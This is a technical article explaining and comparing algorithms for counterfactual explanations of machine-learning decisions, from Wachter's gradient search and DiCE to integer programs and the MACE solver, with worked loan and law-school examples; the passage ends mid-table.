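# Algorithms for counterfactual explanations: constraint optimisers, autoencoders and generative models compared

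## What a counterfactual explanation is and how methods are judged

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would have led a machine-learning model to a different decision. In the usual example, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells the applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations of this kind, which a bank can give without disclosing how its model works.

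A counterfactual explanation such as "your loan would have been approved if your income had been higher" describes only the model's behaviour. It is true if the model would have approved the same application with the higher income, even if income is unrelated to loan repayment. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) notes that applicants who act on the explanation can rely on it only if the bank is still using the same model when they reapply. European law has moved some way towards requiring such information. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough to explain a decision.

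### The general problem

Write x for the factual, the input whose prediction someone wants explained, and x′ for the counterfactual, the altered input. The model is f, and the target class is the prediction that x′ has to obtain, here "approve". Most methods look for an exact or approximate solution to some version of one problem:

minimise cost(x′, x) over all x′
subject to: f(x′) = target class, x′ is plausible, x′ is actionable

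The simplest version keeps only the first constraint. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that this version is still widely used, that the right cost function depends heavily on the application, and that many toolboxes default to a standard distance.

Distance is not the same as effort, though. A distance is the same in both directions, but saving £500 is harder than spending it. Actions also have side effects, such as getting older while taking a degree. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates the question of which profile would have got the loan from the question of which actions would have produced that profile. Answering the second question requires a causal model of how the features influence one another. Such models are rarely available, so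 most algorithms answer the first and use distance to approximate effort.

Researchers built most of these algorithms for classifiers of tables and images. Guidotti's *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them* lists 60 methods, of which 40 accept only tables, six only images and three only text.

### Five criteria

*Validity* is whether the model assigns x′ to the target class. *Proximity* is how close x′ lies to x under a stated distance, and *sparsity* is how few features differ between them. Proximity and sparsity can conflict. Raising a yearly income from $12,000 to $15,000 changes one feature by a lot, while paying off a debt and acquiring a car changes two features but is perhaps less disruptive. Which change counts as smallest depends on the purpose of the explanation.

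*Actionability* is whether x′ changes only features that a person can change, and only in possible directions. A bank balance qualifies, but a credit score does not quite, because it changes only as a result of other things the person does. Birthplace cannot change, and age can only increase. *Plausibility* is whether x′ resembles real data. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student who cannot get a US visa for a conference. Suppose a student with the same record but a different birthplace does get the visa. That counterfactual is plausible but useless as advice. A counterfactual can also be actionable but implausible, if a series of feasible steps leads to a profile unlike any in the training data.

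A demonstration by Guidotti shows that meeting the first three criteria does not guarantee useful advice. Guidotti trained a neural network on the German credit dataset, which holds 1,000 loan records, and asked several methods to explain one refusal. Three of them proposed the same single change, that the applicant should have no telephone. This change is valid, close and as sparse as a counterfactual can be, but it is absurd as advice, although it does reveal something odd that the network has learned. DiCE, a method that follows the model's gradients, raised the applicant's age from 24 to 35.54. One of its answers also changed the purpose of the loan to a category that the dataset labels "(vacation - does not exist?)".

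Benchmarks measure these criteria numerically. *CEL* (2026), a software library that includes a benchmark, reports the success rate in reaching the target, the distance from the factual, the fraction of features changed, and the log-likelihood of the counterfactual under a masked autoregressive flow. The flow is a neural network that estimates how densely data fill each part of the input space. Guidotti also measures the share of counterfactuals that change only actionable features, running time, and *stability*, meaning whether similar applicants get similar explanations.

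Averages of this kind can mislead when a method often fails to find a valid counterfactual. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran one established method on three datasets, about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. On each dataset, the method produced a valid counterfactual for fewer than half of the test cases (755 of 1,625 for mushrooms). A mean distance over the successes leaves out the failed cases, which may well be the harder ones.

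It is also unclear how well these metrics reflect what people want from an explanation. Verma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers proposing methods and found no user studies in them. Liedeker and colleagues later asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals on questions such as whether they were understandable, plausible and satisfying. They compared the ratings with seven computed metrics, including sparsity, proximity and the mean distance to the five nearest training examples. The correlations were generally weak and differed between datasets, and combining more metrics did not reliably predict the ratings any better. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It is therefore good evidence against using any single metric in place of human judgement, but weaker evidence against a moderate correlation between the two.

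### The data manifold

Plausibility is the hardest of the five to define. Most attempts start from the *data manifold*, the small part of the input space in or near which real data lie. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, illustrate it with grey-scale photographs of a car, taken from positions five degrees apart around a circle. Each photograph has 110,592 pixels, so it is a point in a 110,592-dimensional space, but only the camera's position varies between photographs. When the researchers reduced the photographs to their three main directions of variation, the points formed a bent loop. Almost no point off the loop is a picture of that car, and most are not pictures of anything. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, observe that drawing pixel values at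 random would practically never produce a natural image.

This thinness comes from correlation between features. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so images gather near the set where the two values are equal (*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, 2024). The same paper notes that independent features form no such manifold. For a table with weakly related columns, the manifold idea may therefore add little to checking each column separately.

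The nearest valid counterfactual can easily lie off the data manifold. A classifier assigns a class to every point in the input space, including vast regions where it had no training data. The shortest path across its decision boundary depends on how steeply its score rises in each direction, and this path may lead away from the data. A longer path may cross the same boundary while staying among realistic inputs. The mismatch can be extreme for images, where much the same minimisation produces adversarial examples, in which a change too small for a person to notice flips the prediction.

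Two features are enough to show the conflict. Suppose a bank's model sees only income x1 and savings x2, measured on one scale, and approves a loan when

3x1 + x2 ≥ 8.

Past applicants lie close to the line x1 = x2, because people who earn more have usually saved more. The model, however, gives a unit of income three times the weight of a unit of savings. It has refused an applicant at (1, 1), whose score is 4. From that point, a search guided by the model's weights will move in a different direction from one guided by the data.

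### Autoencoders and latent space

Since nobody can write down the manifold of car photographs or loan applicants, many methods learn a substitute for it. The simplest is an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder e compresses an input x into a short list of numbers z = e(x), its *code*, and the decoder g tries to rebuild the input from the code alone. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction error

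‖x − g(e(x))‖²

as small as possible on average over the training data. The code usually has far fewer numbers than the input, so the network can succeed only by exploiting regularities in the data. The space of possible codes is the *latent space*.

One number is enough to encode each applicant in the loan data. The encoder can average income and savings, and the decoder can output that average twice. *A Synthetic Pseudo-Autoencoder Invites Examination of Tacit Assumptions in Neural Network Design* (2025) contains a similar network, with weights set by hand, that stores x and recomputes y for points on the line y = 2x + 5. The loan applicant at (1, 1) has code 1 and comes back unchanged. An applicant at (5, 1), with a high income and little saved, has code 3 and comes back as (3, 3), with a squared error of 4 + 4 = 8. The error grows with distance from the line, so a large error can be a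 sign that an input is unrealistic.

The warning can fail. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that even an autoencoder that reconstructs all real data perfectly may also reconstruct some unrealistic inputs perfectly, and that its decoder may turn codes that did not occur in training into points off the manifold. The small loan autoencoder does both. If no past applicant had an income or savings above 6, then (50, 50) is far from all the real data, yet the autoencoder reconstructs it with zero error and the decoder produces it from the code 50.

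### Ways to define "realistic"

The plausibility constraint has four main forms, which give different results in simple cases. The table applies each form to the two odd applicants above. We assume that past incomes and savings both ranged from 0 to 6, and that the thresholds δ and ε are strict enough to exclude points that are far from the data or badly reconstructed.

| Constraint | Condition on x′ | (5, 1) | (50, 50) |
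|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ranges | each value lies within the range seen in the data | passes | fails |
| Density threshold | the estimated data density at x′ is at least δ | fails | fails |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x′ − g(e(x′))‖² is at most ε | fails | passes |
| Generator's output | x′ = g(z) for some code z | fails | passes |

Range checks are easy to run and catch a negative income or a nonexistent category, but they test each feature separately, so they miss unlikely combinations. A density threshold catches both kinds of problem if the density is estimated well, which gets harder as the number of features grows. Some evaluations instead use the distance to the nearest training examples.

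Using reconstruction error to measure plausibility avoids estimating a density. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) does this with a denoising autoencoder, which is trained to restore inputs deliberately corrupted with noise. Under the generator constraint, the algorithm searches latent space and decodes each candidate, so it never considers an input that the decoder cannot produce. Whether that excludes (50, 50) depends on which codes the algorithm may visit. Other methods avoid the question by returning a real past record or staying close to one.

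The last three rows of the table all depend on a second model learned from the data, in addition to the classifier. If that model is wrong about how applicants are distributed, the counterfactual changes even though the bank's classifier stays the same.

### Ways to define "target class"

The other constraint, f(x′) = target class, in its loosest form lets x′ fall in any class other than the original. With two classes, this is the same as naming the target. The obesity classifier in the study by Liedeker and colleagues had seven classes, so unless a patient names the target class, the explanation may show how to reach a worse one.

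A method may set a stricter condition on the model's score, such as a predicted probability above some level or a wide enough gap between the top two classes. In the loan example, a counterfactual that scores exactly 8 gets the loan, but rounding its income down slightly would lose it. Requiring a score of 10 adds a margin but also requires a larger change from the original application.

Some methods also require x′ to resemble a typical member of the target class, for instance by pulling it towards a *prototype*, an average or representative example. A related check tests whether a second, independently trained classifier also puts x′ in the target class. Both guard against inputs that merely exploit a quirk of the first model. But they are stricter than the applicant's question requires, since the bank's decision depends only on its own model, and an applicant just above the approval threshold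 gets the same loan as a typical approved applicant.

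## Gradient search for the nearest change

The most direct way to find a counterfactual is to adjust an input step by step until the model's score reaches the desired value. Wachter and colleagues did this with the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. Training holds the data fixed and changes the model's weights, whereas their search holds the weights fixed and changes the input. It minimises

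λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

over x′. Here f(x′) is the model's numerical score, y′ is the score the counterfactual should get, and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the target score and the second penalises moving away from the factual. The number λ sets the balance between them. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with a small λ and random values for x′.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective, which gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and move x′ a small step the opposite way. Repeat until the objective stops falling.
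3. If f(x′) is still too far from y′, increase λ and go back to step 2.
4. Repeat the whole search from other random starting points and keep the best result.

The restarts are necessary because a neural network's score varies irregularly with its inputs, so a search that only moves downhill can get stuck in a poor local minimum. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering the different minima as alternative explanations. The method needs useful gradients, which rules out decision trees because their output stays flat and then jumps.

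### The choice of distance

Wachter and colleagues recommend an L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes, with each feature k divided by its *median absolute deviation*:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median of the records' absolute distances from the median of feature k. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely between people. Extreme records affect MADₖ less than they affect the standard deviation. However, if more than half the records have the same value for a yes-or-no feature, MADₖ is zero and the division fails.

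In the loan example, the choice of distance changes the counterfactual. The bank approves when 3x1 + x2 ≥ 8, and the applicant at (1, 1) scores 4. If income and savings vary equally, the weighting makes no difference. Under L1, a unit of change in either feature adds the same distance, but it adds three points through income and only one through savings. The nearest solution therefore changes only income and gives (2.33, 1). Euclidean distance is smaller when the same total change is spread across both features, so the solution splits the change between income and savings in the ratio 3 to 1 and gives (2.2, 1.4).

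Both answers lie off the line x1 = x2, where past applicants are. The nearest approved point on that line is (2, 2), but neither version of the search would return it, because its Euclidean distance is 1.41, against 1.26 for (2.2, 1.4), and its L1 distance is 2, against 1.33 for (2.33, 1). The result also depends on the feature scales. If incomes typically varied only a quarter as much as savings, the weighting would count a change in income four times as heavily as an equal change in savings, and the L1 answer would become (1, 5).

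The rising λ has a side effect that this example also brings out. For a linear score with weights w and a squared Euclidean distance, the objective has an exact solution,

x′ = x + [λm / (1 + λ‖w‖²)] w,

where m = y′ − f(x) is the missing score. Here w = (3, 1), ‖w‖² = 10 and m = 4. With λ = 1 the solution scores 7.64, with λ = 10 it scores 7.96, and with λ = 100 it scores 7.996. The bank would refuse all three. The search approaches the threshold from below and never quite reaches it, so a user has to aim slightly higher than 8 or check the result and correct it. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, note that such methods guarantee neither validity nor nearness when they stop, although Wachter's search found near-best valid answers more often than every method except their own under L1 and Euclidean distance. Nor does it supply an optimality certificate, a proof that no valid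 counterfactual is closer.

### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues tested the effect of the distance function on data about American law students. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict first-year grades from three features: earlier grade-point average, score on the law-school entrance test (LSAT) and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for Black. They chose this dataset knowing that models trained on it tend to show bias against Black students. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the predicted score to be 0, which was the average.

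The first search used an unweighted squared Euclidean distance and changed race to meaningless fractional or negative values, between −1.0 and 0.9. Running the search twice for each student, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and keeping the closer result gave valid values for race but impossible grade averages, including 8.4 and −1.6. Grades span a much narrower range than test scores, so an unweighted distance treats even an absurd change in grades as small. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation brought the grades back to a normal range, and the weighted L1 distance left students' original grades unchanged.

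| Student | Predicted score | Grades, LSAT | Squared distance | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2, white | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3, Black | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| 4, Black | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| 5, white | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.7, 34.9 |

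According to the weighted counterfactuals, Student 5 would have had an average predicted score with an LSAT of 34.9, and Student 3 would have needed an LSAT of 33.5 and to be white. Student 3's counterfactual is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. A counterfactual that omits race does not show that the network ignores race, as Wachter and colleagues point out. The explanations for the white students mention only the test, although the same network scored them. Students 1 and 2 were already above average, so their counterfactuals describe how they could have done worse.

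In a second test, Wachter and colleagues used a network that estimated the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight features, and they searched for changes that would give a risk score of 0.5. They again used the weighted L1 distance and kept every feature within the range seen in the training data. The counterfactuals they reported each changed one or two features. For example, one woman would have scored 0.51 with a serum insulin level of 154.3.

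This search treats the features as independent, though some, such as age and number of pregnancies, are not. Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification for a person checking their record for mistakes, because a clerical error in one entry does not alter the others. The defence is weaker for someone planning what to do next, since a real change in one feature often changes others too.

### Adversarial examples

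Much the same formula already existed as a way of fooling image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes a search for a small change r to an image x that makes a classifier give it a chosen label l. The search minimises

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the classifier is far from giving label l, and the search adjusts c until the classifier gives it. Since c multiplies the distance, lowering c has the same effect as raising λ. The result is an adversarial example.

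Wachter and colleagues described the output of DeepFool, an adversarial attack that looks for the smallest change that flips a classification, as a counterfactual by a different name. They saw one difference in the distance functions, because most attacks make tiny changes to many variables, which no one could read as an explanation. They also suggested that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and warned that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original. Their own objective has no term for this requirement. They thought counterfactuals for images would need more research before anyone could rely on them as explanations.

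In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared Wachter's search with two adversarial attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner. If the model's score is treated as linear near the factual, all three methods move the input along the weights w and can differ only in how far they move it. As λ grows, the exact solution given earlier approaches x + (m/‖w‖²)w. DeepFool reaches that point in a single step if the target score is the decision threshold, and Carlini and Wagner's attack reaches it with a suitable setting of its constant. For the loan applicant, the point is (2.2, 1.4), so an attacker and a bank explaining its decision can compute the same application.

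Under the same linear approximation, Pawelczyk and colleagues also derived upper limits on the gap between the methods' answers when their settings differ, and no gap in their tests on real data exceeded these limits. They then ranked features by how much each method changed them and compared the rankings, with a correlation of 1 meaning identical rankings. For neural networks, the average rank correlation between Wachter's search and the two attacks was 0.92 and 0.93 on census income data, and 0.93 and 0.97 on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. These tests are strong evidence about the version of the search that uses Euclidean distance and lets every feature change. A search that uses weighted L1 distance and keeps some features fixed could give quite different answers from an attack.

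The same calculation can produce a counterfactual explanation, which seems to inform people, or an adversarial example, which seems to deceive a machine. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two are formally equivalent and attribute the difference to meaning, since income has a meaning for a loan applicant that a single pixel does not. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they also differ formally, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual should also be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. In Freiesleben's example, a loan applicant learns that earning €5,000 more and having one fewer loan would secure approval. She could also trick the system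 by claiming two more pets than she has, since the bank is unlikely to check.

By this standard, nobody can tell from the model alone whether a counterfactual is adversarial. The loan formula approves (2.2, 1.4), but whether such a person would repay depends on how borrowers actually behave. Researchers also disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Freiesleben reviews several explanations, including that they lie slightly outside the real data and that they arise from patterns in the data that predict well but that people do not use. If the second explanation is right, a strange-looking counterfactual may accurately reflect what the model has learned.

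### Several counterfactuals at once

A single nearest answer may be one that the applicant cannot act on. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together. It minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms do the same work as in Wachter's objective, averaged over the set. The third rewards diversity. K is a k × k table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries

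Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)),

and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Identical counterfactuals have s = 1 and earn nothing, while two that are far apart earn almost 1. Because the reward for a pair cannot exceed 1, moving them ever further apart soon stops paying.

In the loan example, DiCE could return two copies of (2.33, 1) or a mixed pair, (2.33, 1) and (1, 5). All of these points score exactly 8, so the prediction term is the same for both options. DiCE averages the weighted changes over the features. If both deviations are 1, the copies lie 0.67 from the factual, while the mixed pair lies 1.33 away on average and has a determinant of 0.93. With Mothilal and colleagues' settings, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the last two terms add up to 0.33 for the copies and −0.26 for the mixed pair. The mixed pair therefore has the lower loss,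 and it lets the applicant choose between earning more and saving more. But (1, 5) is also much further from the line of past applicants than (2.33, 1) is. The diversity term spreads the answers out regardless of where the data lie.

In DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues also replace the squared error in the prediction term with a *hinge loss*, which falls to zero once the model's probability for the desired class passes about 0.73. A squared error penalises a score for overshooting the target, and if the target is a probability of 1, the search keeps changing the input after the decision has flipped. DiCE counts any change of category as a distance of 1. During the search, it represents a categorical feature with one number per category, which can be fractional, and at the end it picks the category with the largest number. A final step makes the answers sparser by trying to restore slightly changed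 numerical features to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the prediction stays the same.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten, while searches without the diversity term produced more duplicates and failures as the number rose. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were generally further from the factual. Mothilal and colleagues also tested whether a few counterfactuals could teach someone how the model behaves nearby, using a simple nearest-neighbour classifier in place of a person. The classifier's accuracy rose quickly with the first few examples. On most datasets, it was about as accurate with DiCE's counterfactuals as with those from searches without the diversity term, so diversity mainly helps by offering a wider choice of actions.

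One set of answers shows how uneven that choice can be. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a predicted income of at most $50,000, DiCE returned four ways to cross that line:

- be a married man of 65 with a master's degree;
- be 34 and self-employed, with a doctorate;
- be 47 and married, in a white-collar job, working 33 hours a week instead of 45;
- be married, with a professional degree, working 57 hours a week.

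The last one gives her a professional degree while leaving her age at 22. Mothilal and colleagues found that more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education were infeasible. Most of these added a degree without raising the age, and others took a degree away. They removed such cases after the search with user-supplied rules, for example that more education requires a higher age. This filtering misses any dependency that the user hasn't specified.

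### What the search assumes about data and target

Both methods assume very little about the data manifold. They use the training data for the typical spread of each feature and, optionally, its range. Limits on features are easy to add to a gradient search. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the algorithm can move a value that has left its permitted range back inside after each step, and can freeze a feature by setting its part of the gradient to zero. Range limits would rule out a grade average of 8.4, but not (2.33, 1) or (1, 5), whose values are each within range.

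Gradient search uses so little information about the data that the realism of its counterfactuals depends heavily on the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues tested this by changing how they trained the classifier. During training they repeatedly generated counterfactuals by gradient search and penalised the network when these differed from real members of the target class. They also trained the network to resist half-finished counterfactuals, which they used as adversarial examples. On nine datasets, the average distance between the final counterfactuals and real members of the target class fell by about 16%. The reduction was 59% on an artificial dataset of concentric circles and about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets, with no clear effect on the fourth. The main results come from a version of gradient search with an extra term, so they do not show how much Wachter's original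 method would gain. A bank would also have to retrain any model already in use, and the explanations would then describe the retrained model rather than the one that made the decisions.

Wachter's search and DiCE both treat the target class only as a score to reach. Wachter's search aims for one exact value, while DiCE accepts any value beyond a threshold. Neither requires the counterfactual to resemble a typical approved applicant or to describe someone who would repay the loan.

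## Satisfiability solvers and integer programs

A gradient search can miss a counterfactual that exists, or return one that is not the closest. Exact solvers avoid both problems by using deduction to rule out whole regions of the input space. The classifier, the distance and every restriction on the counterfactual must first be written as inequalities or logical formulae. Linear classifiers such as the loan model are the easiest case, because the condition for approval is already a single inequality.

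### Integer programs for linear classifiers

An integer program minimises a cost subject to inequalities, and some of its variables may take only whole-number values. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) used one to find the cheapest set of changes that turns a refusal into an approval. For each feature j that a person can change, the user lists the permitted changes aⱼ₁, aⱼ₂, … and gives each one a cost cⱼₖ. A variable vⱼₖ is 1 if the solution uses that change and 0 if it does not. For a classifier with weights w that approves when its score f(x) is at least 0, the program is

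minimise Σ cⱼₖvⱼₖ
subject to: f(x) + Σ wⱼaⱼₖvⱼₖ ≥ 0, and Σₖ vⱼₖ ≤ 1 for each feature j

The second constraint allows at most one change per feature. Birthplace cannot change, and education can only increase. In the loan example, suppose the user permits changes in steps of half a unit and the program minimises the size of the change. The solution raises income by 1.5 and gives (2.5, 1), which scores 8.5. The true minimum, a rise of 1.33, falls between two steps, and a finer grid would come closer to it.

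A solver typically starts by dropping the whole-number requirement. This relaxed problem is easier to solve, and its minimum cannot be higher than the original problem's minimum, so it gives a lower bound on the cost. The solver then splits the problem into cases, such as v = 0 and v = 1, computes a bound for each, and discards any case whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far. When no cases remain, that solution is optimal, and the bounds form its optimality certificate. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* that how closely the relaxed problem matches the original often predicts difficulty better than the number of variables does.

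If every case is contradictory, the solver has proved that no permitted change would get this person approved. Ustun and colleagues' solver returned either an optimal solution or such a proof in under 0.1 seconds. The proof covers only the changes listed as permitted. If the loan applicant's income is fixed and savings can rise no higher than 4, the best possible score is 7, and the program correctly finds no solution. If the savings limit is 6, (1, 5) becomes a solution. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend loose limits, combined with a cost that shows when a change is drastic. Their audits define the cost as the largest shift in any feature's percentile, so a cost of 0.25 means the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles.

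In one audit, Ustun and colleagues trained a series of credit models on 30,000 people, with increasing pressure to use few features. The error rate barely changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people were left with no way to get approved. They traced this to a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, which a bank could replace with one about recent defaults. In another audit, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median cost for young adults from 0.14 to 0.66. A gradient search could not have shown that some people had no way to get approved, because it can fail to find a way that exists.

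Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, dealt with a different problem, columns that mix numbers with codes. In a home-loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, the months since the last missed payment can be a number or a special value, such as −7 when the condition does not apply or −9 when there is no record. The step from −7 to −8 is obviously not a month. Russell gives each code its own yes-or-no variable dⱼ, adds another, d₀, for "this entry is a number", and requires

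d₀ + Σ dⱼ = 1
c = F − l + u, with 0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L)d₀ and 0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F)d₀

Here c is the numerical part, F is its default value, and L and U are the lowest and highest permitted numbers. If the entry is a code, d₀ is 0, which forces l and u to 0 and holds c at F. If the entry is a number, c can take any value between L and U. Every solution therefore corresponds to a valid record, which Russell calls a *coherent* counterfactual. Russell estimates that Wachter's approach of fixing each discrete variable in turn would have needed about four million runs on this dataset.

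Russell also obtains several counterfactuals by forbidding the changes already used and solving again. The first of the five law students was white and had an above-average prediction from a logistic regression model. For this student, the method found three separate ways to fall below average: an LSAT of 33.9, a grade average of 2.5, or being Black. Wachter's single nearest counterfactual for the same student, from a different model, involved only the LSAT. Additional counterfactuals can reveal a dependence on race that the nearest one does not show.

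The later answers get steadily stranger. For one refused FICO applicant, the last alternative changed 13 entries, including the age of the oldest account, which rose from 88 months to 803 (about 67 years). The record is coherent because each value is allowed in its own column, but coherence is a much weaker requirement than plausibility.

### MACE

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) introduced MACE in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* to get similar guarantees for nonlinear models. MACE uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that checks whether any values of the variables in a logical formula containing arithmetic make the formula true. If such values exist, the solver returns an example, and otherwise it returns "unsatisfiable".

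MACE joins three formulae with "and". The first is true when the model assigns x′ to the target class, the second when d(x, x′) ≤ δ, and the third when x′ obeys every rule that the user has written. The combined formula has a solution exactly when an acceptable counterfactual exists within distance δ. To find the nearest one, MACE narrows δ by binary search:

1. Set a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit at the largest possible distance, which Karimi and colleagues scale to 1.
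2. Run the solver with δ halfway between the limits.
3. If it returns a counterfactual, keep that counterfactual and lower the upper limit to δ. If it returns "unsatisfiable", raise the lower limit to δ.
4. Repeat until the gap between the limits is no more than a chosen precision ε.

Each run halves the gap, so a precision of 0.001 takes 10 runs and a precision of 0.00001 takes only 17.

When the solver returns a counterfactual, anyone can check it by running the classifier on it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" covers infinitely many inputs, which can't be tested one by one, so the solver instead proves that the formula contradicts itself. Because the formula describes the classifier exactly, this proof shows that no valid counterfactual that obeys the rules lies within δ. The final lower limit is therefore an optimality certificate, guaranteeing that the returned counterfactual is at most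 ε further away than the nearest one.

### Turning a model into a formula

In a decision tree, each leaf corresponds to one chain of conditions. Take a small tree that approves anyone with an income above 2, and otherwise approves only those with savings above 4. With y = 1 for approval, its formula is

(x1 > 2 ∧ y = 1) ∨ (x1 ≤ 2 ∧ x2 > 4 ∧ y = 1) ∨ (x1 ≤ 2 ∧ x2 ≤ 4 ∧ y = 0)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Every applicant satisfies the conditions of exactly one leaf, and that leaf fixes y. To search for an approval, MACE adds y = 1, which eliminates the last bracket. Unlike gradient search, the solver can handle such a tree, because it needs no slope.

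A neural network consists mostly of weighted sums, which are already linear. The difficulty lies in the units between them. A ReLU, the most common kind, takes a sum h and outputs r = max(0, h), which MACE writes as two cases:

(r = h ∧ h ≥ 0) ∨ (r = 0 ∧ h < 0)

An integer program can represent the same unit with one yes-or-no variable b, if it knows that h always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) use this version in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*:

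r ≥ 0, r ≥ h, r ≤ ub, r ≤ h − l(1 − b)

When b = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force r to equal h. When b = 0, the first and third force r to be 0. Each unit doubles the number of possible cases, so 20 units can produce about a million combinations. Solvers can rule out many of these at once, but MACE still took hours on some networks of that size. Newer solvers are much faster.

Despite the "model-agnostic" in its title, MACE requires a model that reduces to linear arithmetic and if-then branches (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*). A curved function such as a sigmoid does not fit this form, but *CONFEX* (2025) notes that an integer program can omit a sigmoid in the last layer, since the raw score already determines the class. The user also needs the model's internal weights or rules, which an outsider questioning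 a bank's decision would not normally have.

### The loan applicant again

For the applicant at (1, 1) and an L1 distance with equal weights, the formula is

3x1 + x2 ≥ 8 ∧ |x1 − 1| + |x2 − 1| ≤ δ

An upper limit of 4 is safe, because (1, 5) is that far away and gets the loan.

| δ | Counterfactual within δ? | Remaining bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | no | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | yes | 1 to 1.5 |
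| 1.25 | no | 1.25 to 1.5 |

The true minimum of 1.33 lies inside the final bracket. The solver returns only points that satisfy the inequality, whereas Wachter's search stopped just short of the threshold. At δ = 2 the solver might return (2, 2), which lies on the line of past applicants. But the formula contains nothing about past applicants, so the search keeps lowering the distance limit and excludes that point by the third run.

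If the applicant cannot earn more, we add the rule x1 = 1. With δ = 4, the only solution is then (1, 5). The solver proves that no solution exists for any smaller δ, so the applicant must add at least 4 units of savings. This answer is valid, actionable and the nearest possible, but it describes someone whose savings are five times their income, unlike any past applicant.

### How much closer the answers are

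Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on three datasets: Adult (census income), Credit (credit-card defaults) and COMPAS. On each they trained a decision tree, a random forest, a logistic regression model and a neural network with two hidden layers of ten units. They explained 500 unfavourable predictions for every combination of model and distance measure, and MACE found a counterfactual every time. On average, its counterfactuals were 70.2% closer than those of the competing methods on Adult, 75.4% closer on Credit and 21.1% closer on COMPAS.

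These averages depend heavily on the methods MACE was compared with. One returned the nearest existing record with the desired prediction, another was a heuristic for trees and forests, and the third was Ustun and colleagues' integer program, which applied only to logistic regression. On Adult, with L1 distance and the finest precision, MACE's counterfactuals for logistic regression were 93% closer than the nearest record but only 5% closer than the integer program's. However, the integer program returned a usable counterfactual for just 18% of these people, because its software did not fully support categorical features. Karimi and colleagues did not include gradient search, so the comparison does not measure how much closer certified counterfactuals are than those found by Wachter's method.

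Karimi and colleagues also measured the effect of actionability rules. Many of the nearest counterfactuals for the random forest on Adult changed the person's age, and some lowered it. They held age fixed and reran the cases where it had changed, then allowed age only to stay the same or rise and reran the cases where it had fallen.

| Distance measure | Changed age | Added distance with age fixed | Lowered age | Added distance if age cannot fall |
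|---|---|---|---|---|
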